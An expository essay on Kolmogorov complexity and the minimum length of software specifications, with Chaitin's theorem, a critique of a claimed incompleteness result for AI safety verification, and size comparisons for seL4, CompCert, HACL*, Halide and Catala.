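The same paper does have such a proof for Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. The circuits work on whole numbers of any size, with gates that compute sums with constant coefficients, take the larger of two numbers, test for zero, and divide by a constant, rounding down. For each n, there is a specification of size polynomial in n that requires a circuit with at least 2^Ω(n) gates. The inputs for which these specifications have a solution form a pattern whose period is doubly exponential in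 n, and a circuit needs exponentially many division gates to reproduce a period that long.

This lower bound depends on the choice of gates. A program with loops can try one output after another, and for these specifications needs only polynomial length.

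## Why the shortest length cannot be computed or certified

We can prove size gaps for transducers and circuits because those notations are limited. In a general-purpose language, nobody can say how far a given specification is from the minimum length.

Suppose someone has a 2,000-bit program that prints a certain table and wants to know whether a shorter one exists. There are finitely many shorter programs, but running them all may not settle the question, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the table. Lewis describes a search that runs all the candidates side by side and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the table so far. This length eventually falls to K, but the search doesn't show when that has happened.

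No other method can compute K either. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute K for any string. We add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose K is at least two million. Such a string exists because there are too few short programs to produce every string. The loop takes perhaps a thousand bits, so a program of about 1,001,000 bits prints a string that no program under two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the million-bit program can't exist. The same argument works for a program of any length if we replace two million with a large enough number. In general, as Grünwald and Vitányi write, a computable K would imply m ≤ 2 log m + c for some constant c and every m, which is false once m is large.

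Complexity within a time limit, K^t, is computable for a finite table because we can stop each candidate at the limit. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this version "merely" exponentially hard. But exhaustive search is still impractical, as Lewis's example shows. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰ texts of 100 bytes, so a computer that examines a billion a second would need more than 10²²⁴ years to examine them all.

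### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem also limits our ability to prove that a particular object has no short program, even if we don't need a method that works for every object.

Let T be a proof system that proves only true statements, and let t be the length of its checker in bits. Consider a program that goes through all texts in order of length and tests whether each is a valid proof in T of a statement of the form "K(x) > m", with a particular string in place of x. When it finds such a proof, it prints that string. Its length is t + c + 2 log₂ m, where c covers the search code and a definition of K, and the last term is for writing down m and marking where it ends. If T proves any such statement, the program halts and prints x, so K(x) is at most the program's length. The statement is also true, so K(x) is greater than m. Hence

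m < t + c + 2 log₂ m

HOL Light's kernel is 16,000 characters long, so t is about 128,000 bits. If c is 32,000 bits, the inequality fails for every m of 160,035 or more. In that case, HOL Light can't prove that any specific object has a complexity above 160,035 bits, which is about 500 lines of code.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems, and the limit roughly equals this complexity. HOL Light's kernel may not be the shortest checker for its logic, so the true limit could be lower. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates the limit at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language.

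Only finitely many strings have a complexity below the limit. All the others have a complexity above it, but we can't prove this in T for any of them. If we toss a coin 200,000 times, the chance that the resulting string has a program of 100,000 bits or fewer is below 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. We can be as sure as we like that the string is complex, but we still can't prove it in T. We could add the statement that it is complex to T as an axiom, but the axiom has to contain the string, so the new theory is about as complex as the string.

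Chaitin also identified the missing information as Ω, the probability that a program halts if its bits are chosen by tossing a coin. Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could determine which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs side by side, adding 2⁻ˡ to a total whenever a program of l bits halted, until the total reached the number formed by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits still running then would never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω. With the first 2,000 bits of Ω, the owner of the 2,000-bit program could find out whether a shorter one exists. But a theory with N bits of axioms can determine at most N + 7,581 bits of Ω, as Chaitin reports in *The Limits of Mathematics* for one version of his 1994 course notes.

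The theorem carries over from strings to behaviours. When the search finds a proof that the behaviour of some program p has complexity above m, it runs p instead of printing a string. The shortest exact specification of a behaviour has a length within a constant of K, so the limit applies to specifications too. Suppose an exact specification has a thousand lines, or 320,000 bits. To prove in HOL Light that no 600-line specification could replace it, we would have to prove that the behaviour has a complexity of about 190,000 bits, which is beyond the limit. The limit also applies to loose specifications if they are checkable and always have an acceptable output. The search then looks for a proof that every behaviour a specification allows is complex, and searches for outputs that meet that specification.

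The length of any published specification or program is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum. Once a specification is much longer than the checker, nobody can prove that it is close to minimal.

### The DES tables again

The DES S-boxes are too small for the theorem to rule out a proof that they have no short description. Chaitin gives the limit for a theory with N bits of axioms as N + 2,359 bits, and the tables have only 2,048. Such a proof might exist, but it would be hard to find. To show that no program under 600 bits prints the tables, we would have to rule out about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ programs, including those that never halt. By comparison, the proof for the five-state busy beaver covered only 181 million machines.

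De Meyer and Vaudenay's classes leave about 691 bits of choice. If the IBM team picked each row at random from those classes, the counting argument implies that the chance that a description more than 20 bits shorter exists is below one in a million. But this statistical evidence depends on how the team worked in the 1970s, which nobody outside it knows.

If someone found a short rule for the tables tomorrow, the best known upper bound on their complexity would drop, but the complexity itself would stay the same. A commenter on Aaronson's blog questioned this using Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from the study of chaos that became easy to calculate only after Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered what they were. Aaronson replied that the discovery didn't change their complexity, any more than a number becomes composite when somebody first writes it down.

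### Estimating the size of software

Lewis's 2001 paper applies these results to project planning. Software companies and consultants claimed at the time that they could estimate a project's size, cost and duration objectively. Lewis takes "objectively" to mean by a repeatable procedure that gives different people the same answer, and he assumes that any such procedure is an algorithm. If K is the right measure of a project's complexity, no algorithm can calculate it.

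Lewis argues that historical data can't replace a measure of complexity. Suppose a company finds that its programmers finish a set of exercises in 3.7 hours on average, and then bids for an operating system. The data don't show how much more complex an operating system is than an exercise, which the company needs to know to make its estimate. Lewis also cites Chris Kemerer's test of four estimation models on 15 completed projects, in which the average errors ranged from 85 percent to more than 700 percent of the actual development time.

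An estimate doesn't have to be exact, so Lewis also considers an estimator E that never falls below K and never exceeds it by more than a fixed number of bits b. For any program p, K(p) would then be one of only b + 1 values. A program that had p for free could run the estimator and would need only log₂(b + 1) more bits to pick out the right value. K(K(p) | p) would therefore stay below some constant for every p, but no such constant exists. (Lewis infers this from the uncomputability of K. It needs a stronger theorem, which Péter Gács proved in 1974. Lewis also describes the estimate as picking out a set of programs, which would be far too large for a short index; the argument needs a set of possible values.)

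A quicker proof uses a short program that finds the first string for which E is at least m + b. The string's K is at least m, which leads to the same contradiction as before. The proof also rules out estimators that are always within a factor of two of K, if the program instead looks for the first string with E at least 2m.

These arguments only exclude estimators that are right for every input. Lewis leaves open the possibility that different programs could each handle some of the inputs, or that one estimator could be accurate up to some useful size. He adds that nobody could measure the bias of a statistical estimator of K, because the true values are unknown. He is right about K, but a company wants to know the size of the program it will actually write, and it can check that estimate once the project is over, as Kemerer did for development times.

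Lewis (2001), in *Can Software Schedules Be Estimated?*, introduced the paper to readers of Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers. One reader replied that a team building its 57th online shop can estimate very well. Another thought this didn't help much, because programmers can copy the parts they already know how to build, which leaves mostly work that is new to the team. Two months later, Slashdot's *Are There Limits to Software Estimation?* linked to a further analysis by Charles Connell, and another long discussion followed. One reader objected that Lewis's results concern programs of minimal size and don't carry over to longer ones. Another argued that a formula for estimating would be of little use on most projects, because their specifications are incomplete and wrong.

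The objection about minimal size seems to me the strongest, if "minimal" also means ignoring speed. A complete formal specification gives an upper limit on K through the search program, but that limit is a poor guide to the length of a program that runs at a usable speed. In his own challenge, Lewis similarly asks how long a team would need to write a program that settles Goldbach's conjecture. The program only has to print "true" or "false", so its K is tiny whichever answer is right, and all the difficulty lies in finding out which. *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* treats program size as a rough lower bound on effort and warns that confusing the two would be a grave error.

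Lewis complained that many readers had misunderstood him. He claims only that estimates rest on experience and judgement, not that they are impossible or useless. On that reading, most of his critics agreed with him.

### Generators and compressors

Brooks asked in 2003 for a measure of the information in a structure. He wrote that a car is more complex than a rowboat, but we can't say how many times more complex. Heering (2003), in *Quantification of structural information*, pointed out that the comparison makes sense only relative to a set of components whose internal structure we agree to ignore. We consider a wooden boat simple only because nature supplies the wood, and a recipe for making wood from basic chemicals might be very long. In software, libraries supply such components.

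Heering then proposed "generative software complexity", the length of the shortest program generator that outputs a program's text. Code full of near-copies has low generative complexity, because a generator can produce the copies from one template. As Heering says, this measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, and is therefore uncomputable. Random bits in a comment raise it without changing what the program does, so it differs from the complexity of the behaviour. It is still an upper bound on the behaviour's K, up to a constant, because a generator followed by a tiny script that runs its output is a program with the same behaviour.

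Heering thought that a useful computable approximation might exist. The argument against estimators shows that it can't come with a guarantee of accuracy, but upper bounds are easy to get. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that the length of a compressed file plus the length of the decompression program is an upper bound on the original file's complexity. As a practical use of compression, Aaronson mentions that two DNA sequences are probably related if they compress much better together than separately.

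*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* criticizes the many scientists who think a file compressor lets them calculate K. The AES S-box is a counterexample. It contains each of the 256 byte values exactly once, so the compressor gzip finds no repeats or frequent bytes to exploit, and its output is slightly longer than the table. The 160-character Python program is shorter than the table because it uses the rule that generates the table.

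A language model can also serve as a compressor. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns a piece with probability q into about log₂(1/q) bits. A model that has learned a lot about code should assign high probability to most of a typical program, and so encode it in few bits. But the decoder also needs the model. If the model has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the upper bound for a single file grows by 16 billion bits. Without those bits, the short code bounds only the file's conditional complexity given the model.

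Lower bounds exist for whole classes of behaviours. Suppose a tax authority has to make 500 independent yes-or-no decisions about its rules, and every combination gives a different behaviour. By the counting argument used for the 2,048-bit tables, fewer than one in a million of the possible systems has an exact specification shorter than 480 bits. If the authority's decisions follow no pattern, its specification almost certainly needs at least 480 bits. A reader can't verify that there is no pattern, but can ask whether a specification much longer than its list of decisions needs to be that long.

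One can also prove that a description is the shortest in a restricted language. For example, an efficient method finds the smallest deterministic finite automaton equivalent to a given one by merging states that no further input could tell apart. But the size of that automaton doesn't indicate how short a program in a general-purpose language could be, as the 74-character program for a task with 2¹⁰²⁴ states showed.

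### Does this limit the verification of AI systems?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, draws a much broader conclusion from Chaitin's theorem, that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour of an AI system once the behaviour is complex enough, however much computing power is available.

Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x, which contains an input z (such as a road scene), the system's output y (such as a steering decision) and a policy Π. P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. He assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, making up at least a fixed fraction of all strings of length m for infinitely many m. It follows by counting that some of them have high complexity. His theorem is that for any proof system T that proves only true statements, and for all sufficiently large n, T can't prove any statement of the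 form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on P. The proof is Chaitin's, and T fails because of the second half of the statement. Hasan's corollary drops that half and concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant instances above any fixed complexity. This doesn't follow, and it is false for many policies.

For example, a rule might require that a car's planned speed not exceed the speed limit, with both written as 8-bit numbers. Slightly more than half of all combinations comply, so compliant strings are as plentiful as Hasan requires. The road scene may also include a camera image with millions of bits of random noise, which makes K(x) enormous. T can still prove that the car complies by comparing the two numbers. T can likewise prove compliance with any policy that a program can check, because it can reproduce the check step by step.

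For policies that no program can check, there are compliant instances that T cannot prove compliant, but complexity isn't the reason. For example, if the rule is that a program must never halt, the 215-state machine complies as long as ZF is consistent, but ZF can't prove that it does, even though the machine's table takes only about 4,200 bits. ZF can easily prove that a program containing a million random bits never halts if the program loops forever on its first line.

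*Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, by Calude and Jürgensen, connects unprovability and complexity more closely. It proves that a theory's theorems can't be much more complex than the theory itself, for "an appropriate measure of complexity". The bound fails for ordinary K, since a theory can prove "x = x" for every string x, however complex. The paper also proves that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows.

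That result concerns typical sentences, but engineers don't pick programs at random. They usually have a reason to expect a program to work, and a proof spells out that reason. When the reason is only a guess, there can be no known proof. For example, nobody has proved that a program that tries all the possibilities can always split an even number greater than 2 into two primes. That program is only a few lines long, so complexity isn't the obstacle there either.

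Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, so that the verifier only has to check it. This may well be a good design, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But his definition of a verifier already counts an instance as certified if any proof of it exists in T. An instance that T can't certify has no proof to attach, so if his corollary were true, the remedy would fail on the same instances.

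## Specification and code sizes in verified systems

The length of a program that meets a specification splits into four parts, and only one of them limits how short the specification can be. Let p be the program, f its behaviour and f₀ the simplest acceptable behaviour. Let t be the time limit that p itself just meets. Then

length of p = K(f₀) + [K(f) − K(f₀)] + [K^t(f) − K(f)] + [length of p − K^t(f)]

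This holds for any numbers, because everything on the right cancels except the length of p. All four terms use the language p is written in.

| Part | Formula | What the text does |
|---|---|---|
| Core | K(f₀) | produces the simplest acceptable behaviour |
| Choices | K(f) − K(f₀) | produces a more complex behaviour that is also acceptable |
| Speed | K^t(f) − K(f) | makes the program run as fast as p |
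| Surplus | length of p − K^t(f) | everything else |

None of the parts can be negative. No acceptable behaviour is simpler than f₀, so the choices add zero or more bits. K^t is never less than K, so the speed requirement also adds zero or more bits. p is one of the programs that compute f within t, so the shortest such program can't be longer than p.

By the lower bound, a specification must be about as long as the core, but it can leave out the rest of the program. Both code for speed and choices can therefore make a program longer than its specification. The program that used a million random bits to choose between the next prime and the one after it was long because of its choices, and it would have been faster without them. A programmer may also choose a more complex behaviour because it is quicker to compute, and the identity counts the extra text under choices.

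K is uncomputable, so any division of a real program into these parts is a judgement based on other programs for the same task. If a shorter program has the same behaviour and speed, the difference in length is certainly surplus.

### Eighty programs for one task

Prechelt (2000), in *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl*, collected 80 programs that 74 programmers had written for a single task. The program reads a phone number and prints every way to spell it in words, using a dictionary and a fixed code that assigns letters to digits. Three of the 24 Java programs illustrate the four parts:

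| Lines, without comments | Time for the test file |
|---|---|
| 107 | 31 minutes |
| 186 | 12 seconds |
| 614 | 12 seconds |

All three programs gave only correct answers on this file and had the same low score on a second file, where many of the Java programs crashed at the first phone number without any digits. If they also behave alike on every other input, then at least 428 of the 614 lines are unnecessary, because 186 lines are enough for the same speed. The 79 lines between the shortest program and the middle one are a rough estimate of how much extra code the speed requires. The true number could be higher or lower, since a better programmer might shorten either program. Choices left open by the task explain almost none of the difference in length, because Prechelt found only two small ambiguities, one about phone numbers without digits and one about a space at the end of a line.

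The longest Java program was 5.7 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was 5.5 in Tcl, 5.4 in Python, 3.4 in C++ and 2 in C, although C had only five programs. DeMarco and Lister's benchmarks had a spread of ten to one. Lewis concluded from this spread that a team that writes many lines per hour may be less productive than it appears, because the problem may not need that many lines.

A tenfold difference in length between programs that do the same job is probably near the extreme. The Shape of Code's *Expected variability in a program's SLOC* (2017) estimates from six samples, one of them 6,300 C programs for a contest problem, that the standard deviation of program length is about a quarter of the mean. If lengths follow a bell curve, a tenfold range needs programs 3.3 standard deviations above and below the mean, and fewer than one program in a thousand is that far from it in either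 direction. Real lengths may well be more skewed. Still, when a program is two or three times as long as its specification, ordinary differences between programmers could explain the whole gap.

In Prechelt's data, faster programs were not always longer. Longer C programs tended to be much faster (the correlation between length and run time was −0.88), but longer programs in Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl tended to be slower. The fastest design in C, C++ and Java was a tree with ten branches at each node, one for each digit, which programmers had to build by hand. The scripting-language programs mostly used lookup tables built into their languages, so their programmers did not have to write that code.

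### Short specifications: sorting, cryptography and image processing

The 81-character specification of sorting had a fast program of 91 characters. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* calls its own sorting specification, in the proof assistant Coq, a long description, although it states the same two conditions as the 81-character version. Python's built-in sorting routine is long mainly for speed. When it sorts records by date, it also keeps records with the same date in their original order, although the specification allows them to appear in any order. Keeping that order probably takes very little text.

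Cryptographic functions have exact specifications that leave no choices open, because two computers that encrypt or sign messages differently can't communicate. In "HACL*: A Verified Modern Cryptographic Library" (2017), Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué and three colleagues reported the sizes of functions they had verified in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. Their tools translate the programs into C.

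| Function | Specification | F* code with proofs | C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salsa20 (encryption) | 70 lines | 651 | 372 |
| Poly1305 (message authentication) | 45 | 3,208 | 451 |
| SHA-512 (hashing) | 120 | 737 | 357 |
| X25519 (key exchange) | 73 | 1,901 | 798 |
| Ed25519 (signatures) | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 |
| Total | 456 | 13,716 | 4,457 |

The C code is almost ten times as long as the specifications. Much of the length comes from arithmetic on large numbers. Poly1305, for example, treats a message as a series of large numbers and calculates with them modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. The specification just adds, multiplies and takes the remainder, since F* has whole numbers of any size. A processor multiplies 64-bit numbers, so the C code has to split each large number into pieces, multiply the pieces separately and keep track of the carries.

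C programs for these functions don't have to be long, so this isn't part of the core. In 2014, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues released TweetNaCl, a C library that contains all five functions and fits into 100 tweets, which then meant at most 14,000 characters. At 40 characters a line, the 456 lines of specification come to about 18,000 characters and the 4,457 lines of C to about 178,000. The shortest known C program is therefore slightly shorter than the specifications, in line with the two-sided result for exact specifications, and the verified C code is more than ten times as long as it has to be. Most of the extra length is probably there to make the code faster, since TweetNaCl is considerably slower than libraries written for speed.

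Some of the surplus text is useful for reasons other than speed. Diminished Capacity describes Paul Kocher's discovery that an attacker can work out a secret key by measuring how much time or power a device needs to encrypt something. The developers of HACL* therefore also made sure that the code never branches on secret data. Running time isn't part of behaviour as defined here, so any extra text needed to prevent these attacks counts as surplus, as does text that saves memory or makes the program easier to read.

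Halide, a language for image processing, comes closest to measuring directly how much extra code speed requires, because programmers write the calculation (the algorithm) separately from the instructions for running it quickly (the schedule). Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and colleagues introduced it in "Decoupling Algorithms from Schedules for Easy Optimization of Image Processing Pipelines" (2012). One example is a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. The algorithm takes two lines, one that averages three neighbours horizontally and one that averages three of the results vertically. The schedule takes two more lines, which divide the image into tiles, distribute them over the processor's cores and process eight pixels with each instruction. A plain C++ version takes 9.94 milliseconds per megapixel. The Halide version takes 0.90, the same as a much longer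 C++ version that an expert optimised by hand.

The paper also compares four complete programs with existing code:

| Task | Halide algorithm | Halide schedule | Existing code | Time, Halide and existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 34 lines | 6 | 122 (C++) | 80 and 472 ms |
| Turning raw camera data into a photo | 145 | 23 | 463 (C and assembly) | 741 and 772 ms |
| Adjusting local contrast | 62 | 7 | 262 (C++) | 158 and 335 ms |
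| Outlining an object | 148 | 7 | 67 (MATLAB) | 55 and 3,800 ms |

The schedules make up 43 of the 432 lines of Halide, or about a tenth. This understates how much code speed requires, because the schedules are short only when Halide's compiler, which all these programs share, carries them out. In the first three rows, the existing code is 88, 318 and 200 lines longer than the Halide algorithm. Most of the extra lines are optimizations that the programmer had to write out, and the rest are due to the wordiness of C++ and assembly. The MATLAB program is shorter than the Halide algorithm and far slower, so it contained hardly any code for optimization.

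A Halide algorithm works as an exact specification because changing the schedule isn't supposed to change the image. This depends on the compiler being correct, which Ragan-Kelley and colleagues don't prove.

### seL4

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. A microkernel is a small kernel that leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what is, to their knowledge, the first complete verification of a general-purpose kernel. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to the website of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof doesn't cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

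The team wrote the kernel's behaviour down three times. The abstract specification describes the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel). The executable specification is a working prototype in the language Haskell, which a tool translates into the notation of the proof assistant Isabelle. The third version is the C code that people run, which the team also translated into Isabelle.

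| Text | Original lines | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 |
| C code | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 |

In seL4, the proof that the executable specification meets the abstract one is 110,000 lines long, and the proof that the C code meets the executable specification is another 55,000. Libraries and generated proofs bring the total to 200,000 lines. By 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems, new features and additional proofs had brought all seL4-related proof files to about 500,000 lines.

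Klein and colleagues say that the specification is a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation, 4,900 lines against 15,000. It is a little more than half as long as the C code as programmers wrote it, and 86 percent as long as the Haskell prototype. The figure of a third probably exaggerates the gap, because automatic translation more than doubles the length of the prototype, while people wrote the abstract specification directly in Isabelle.

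The team connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran part of an embedded operating system on it. So 5,700 lines of Haskell are enough for a kernel with all the behaviour in the executable specification, not counting the runtime system that every Haskell program needs. The team wrote a C version, which is 3,000 lines longer, because the Haskell runtime is much larger than seL4 and pauses to clean up memory, which is unacceptable in a real-time system. C also allowed them to optimise small details. The extra lines are therefore mostly there for speed and predictable timing, and because C is wordier than Haskell.

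The prototype already contains other text that is there for speed. In the abstract specification, the records of which permission derives from which form a tree. The prototype stores them as a doubly linked list, in which every entry points to its two neighbours. It also keeps a queue of waiting threads (the running parts of programs) for each priority, so that the kernel can quickly find a thread to run. The queues repeat information that the kernel already has, and the team had to prove that the two copies always agree.

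The scheduler, which decides what runs next, also shows how much the specification leaves open. The abstract specification describes it in a few lines, which allow the kernel to pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The prototype's policy is one of many that these lines permit: it looks for the highest priority first and takes turns among threads of equal priority. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would also satisfy the specification, but no user's program would run again. The simplest acceptable kernel may therefore be far simpler than any useful one. If so, the 4,900 lines are well above the lower bound, much as the specification of part thicknesses was far longer than the program that made every part 255 millimetres thick.

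Much of the specification records details that nobody could derive from a general idea of what a kernel does. Every program that runs on seL4 depends on the exact format of each system call's arguments and on the error codes, so the specification has to include them. The proof also revealed limits of the C code, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, and the team added 34 of these limits to the specifications because users need to know them.

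In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) measured the length of the specification and the code for each function that seL4 offers to programs. Specification length correlated strongly with code length. Neither was significantly related to function points, an industry measure of what software does for its users, which were counted from the seL4 manual. The correlation fits the view that most of the C code elaborates on something in the specification, but it comes from a single system in which the same group wrote both texts.

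### CompCert and the meaning of C

A compiler translates a program into another language, usually machine code. To specify a C compiler, we need a formal definition of what C programs do and another of what machine code does. The specification requires the translated program to do what the original does. Stating that requirement takes a few lines, but the definitions take thousands.

Xavier Leroy, who led the development of the verified compiler CompCert, reported its size in "Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler" (2009). The Coq text had 42,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. About 10 percent (roughly 4,200 lines) defined the meaning of the languages, 14 percent (roughly 5,900 lines) was the compiler itself, and 76 percent was proof. A reader doesn't need all 4,200 lines of definitions, because some cover intermediate languages used only between CompCert's translation steps.

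Diminished Capacity says that a formal definition of C is much, much smaller than the source code of any compiler. This is clearly right for a compiler such as GCC, which has millions of lines. But for CompCert, the definitions are about 70 percent as long as the compiler, or somewhat less if the intermediate languages are excluded.

Much of a compiler's code makes the translated programs run faster. The accounting above counts this code as choices, because K^t measures the running time of the compiler and not of the programs it produces. The translated program is the compiler's output, so when a compiler keeps a variable in a fast register instead of memory, it chooses one acceptable output over another. The same code would count as code for speed if we measured the translated program instead.

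The size of the choices depends on the specification. Leroy notes that CompCert's theorem applies only if compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejects every program with an error message is correct. The core is then almost zero, and nearly the whole compiler consists of choices, speed and surplus. If the compiler also had to accept every valid program, it could output a fixed C interpreter, already in machine code, joined to a copy of the source text. This output would behave like the C program but run slowly. The core would then be about the length of the interpreter, which contains the same information as the definition of C.

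### Long specifications: instruction sets and tax law

An instruction set architecture defines what each instruction of a processor does, and Sail is a language for writing such definitions. "ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS" (2019), by Alasdair Armstrong and colleagues, presented Sail models detailed enough to boot operating systems. The handwritten RISC-V model had several thousand lines, and the Arm model, translated from Arm's own machine-readable description, had tens of thousands.

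Instruction set specifications are long because they have a large incompressible core. In RISC-V, the machine code for adding two registers has the bits 0110011 at its lower end and zeros in two other fields. Subtraction differs from it in one bit. The designers could have assigned the bits in many other ways, but every existing RISC-V program depends on this assignment. The specification therefore has to list the codes, just as the DES standard has to list its S-boxes. It also has to give the rules for memory protection, interrupts and dozens of special registers.

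Sail can turn a model into an emulator, a program that runs machine code written for another processor. The specification is then almost the whole program, and their lengths differ by a constant. A physical processor that meets the same specification is vastly more complicated, almost entirely for the sake of speed. It starts instructions before earlier ones have finished, guesses which way a program will branch and keeps copies of recently used data. The relative length of a specification therefore depends on the implementation, since the same Sail model is about as long as the emulator but a tiny fraction of the length of the processor's design.

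Law is similar, except that there is no fast implementation to compare. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala in "Catala: A Programming Language for the Law" (2021). A programmer copies an article of law into the source file and writes the corresponding code below it, so that a lawyer can check the code against the law. Many laws state a general rule and then exceptions to it, and Catala code has the same structure. A compiler turns the Catala code into an ordinary program.

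One of the paper's examples is section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profit from selling a home. The seller doesn't pay tax on the first $250,000 of profit if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. For a married couple filing together, the limit is $500,000 under further conditions, and in general the exclusion is available only once every two years. The amounts, periods and conditions are independent decisions by legislators. A formal specification must include all of them, and a program that includes them needs little more than a few date comparisons and a subtraction.

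So for tax law the specification is nearly as long as the shortest program, and the lower bound is nearly tight. When the program a tax office uses is many times longer than the Catala version, the extra length is much more likely to come from surplus, such as old rules and several copies of the same rule, than from optimization for speed, because a simple calculation for one household is fast anyway.

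### Verified programs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. He expects AI to make proofs much less work, because a proof checker rejects any mistake and the AI can try again. The main difficulty would then be getting the specification right, which still takes expertise but is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Easier proofs wouldn't make specifications shorter, because the lower bound doesn't depend on proof length, but they would make it more common for people to rely on a specification without ever seeing the code.

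In February 2026 Leo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that Claude had translated the compression library zlib into Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level and for any data up to a size limit. Its statement takes only a few lines, far fewer than the library.

Almost none of that difference has to do with the core, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged satisfy the theorem. Suppose we add a definition of zlib's format to the specification and require the compressed file to follow it. This fixes what the decompressor does with any valid file, so its core is now about as large as the format definition. The compressor still doesn't have to compress anything, because the format allows blocks of uncompressed data. A program that puts a few bytes of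 header in front of each block of its input is correct, even though it skips the search for repeated passages, which is the reason people use zlib.

The AI-written banking software, whose developers relied on one proved invariant about conserving money, followed the same pattern. In both cases the proved statement is short because it leaves most of what users want up to the implementation. A better measure would be the length of a specification that also rules out the useless programs.

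The four parts also help explain why the measured systems may give too favourable a picture. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, the field's best-known successes, as naturally suited to formal specification, but calls them a tiny and very unrepresentative niche. It predicts that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

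Galois spent several years working on a formal specification of the PDF document format. Most of the documents in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. People blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents, and each does it slightly differently. A specification that matched one reader exactly would have to include all its repairs, many of which are accidents of its code. A looser specification could allow any sensible repair, but someone would have to decide which repairs are sensible. Galois ended up with a specification that neither matches existing readers nor defines what they should do.

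When Galois asked clients for a specification, it often received two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. Tests are another substitute, and they can be even longer. Diminished Capacity reports that SQLite, a database system known for its reliability, has 155,000 lines of C and about 92 million lines of tests, nearly 600 times as many. A test usually gives the correct result for one situation, so a collection of tests resembles the table of inputs and outputs that a one-line formula replaced for the integer square root. A formal specification of SQLite would probably be far shorter than its tests, since 155,000 lines of C are enough to pass them all.

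## Shared knowledge: libraries, standards and language models

The line counts in the previous section leave out whatever the specifications refer to. HACL*'s 120 lines for SHA-512, for instance, rely on F*'s definition of whole numbers. A specification can also refer to the entire function it describes. In Python, after the line `import hashlib`, this is an exact specification of SHA-256:

```
y==hashlib.sha256(x).digest()
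```

These 29 characters come to 232 bits. The two lines of Python that generate SHA-256's sixty-four constants take about 700 bits, so the text clearly names the function rather than describing it. A name only has to distinguish the function from the others that a reader might look up. Ten bits can pick out one function from a library of 1,024, however long the functions are.

Conditional complexity measures how much such a text has to contain. If a library L comes free, the lower bound for a text s limits only K(f₀ | L), the complexity of the simplest acceptable behaviour given the library. An auditor who has to trust the result needs to count more than this. Let L′ be the part of the library that the text uses, including any definitions that those definitions use in turn. If we paste L′ into the same file as the text and the k bits of search code, we get a program that needs no library.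 So

K(f₀) ≤ |s| + |L′| + k

A specification that uses a library can therefore be shorter than the original bound by at most the length of the part it uses. The auditor has to trust that part too.

This is still worthwhile because a hundred specifications can cite the same standard, and an auditor who has read it once needs only its name afterwards. Other people have read it as well, and a mistake in a SHA-256 implementation soon shows up because its outputs differ from everyone else's.

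A short reference works only if the writer and reader look up the same thing. If somebody changes one constant in a copy of the library, the same 29 characters specify a different function. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers state what they want, notes that a library can change within hours or days of a programmer starting to use it. A 256-bit fingerprint of the library's text is enough to identify the version. Nothing similar works for the reference in "y is a valid PDF file", because Galois found no agreed set of valid files.

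### The average length of a request

K(f | L) concerns a single behaviour. Claude Shannon's noiseless coding theorem of 1948 gives a similar bound for the average over many requests. It also covers shared knowledge of what people usually want, which no library contains.

Suppose a software company receives four kinds of request, which make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the total. Customers could identify each kind with two bits. If they use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 instead, with the shortest for the most common kind, the average falls to 1.75 bits. No other code has a lower average, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the requests, which is the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over the four kinds, where p is the probability of each kind.

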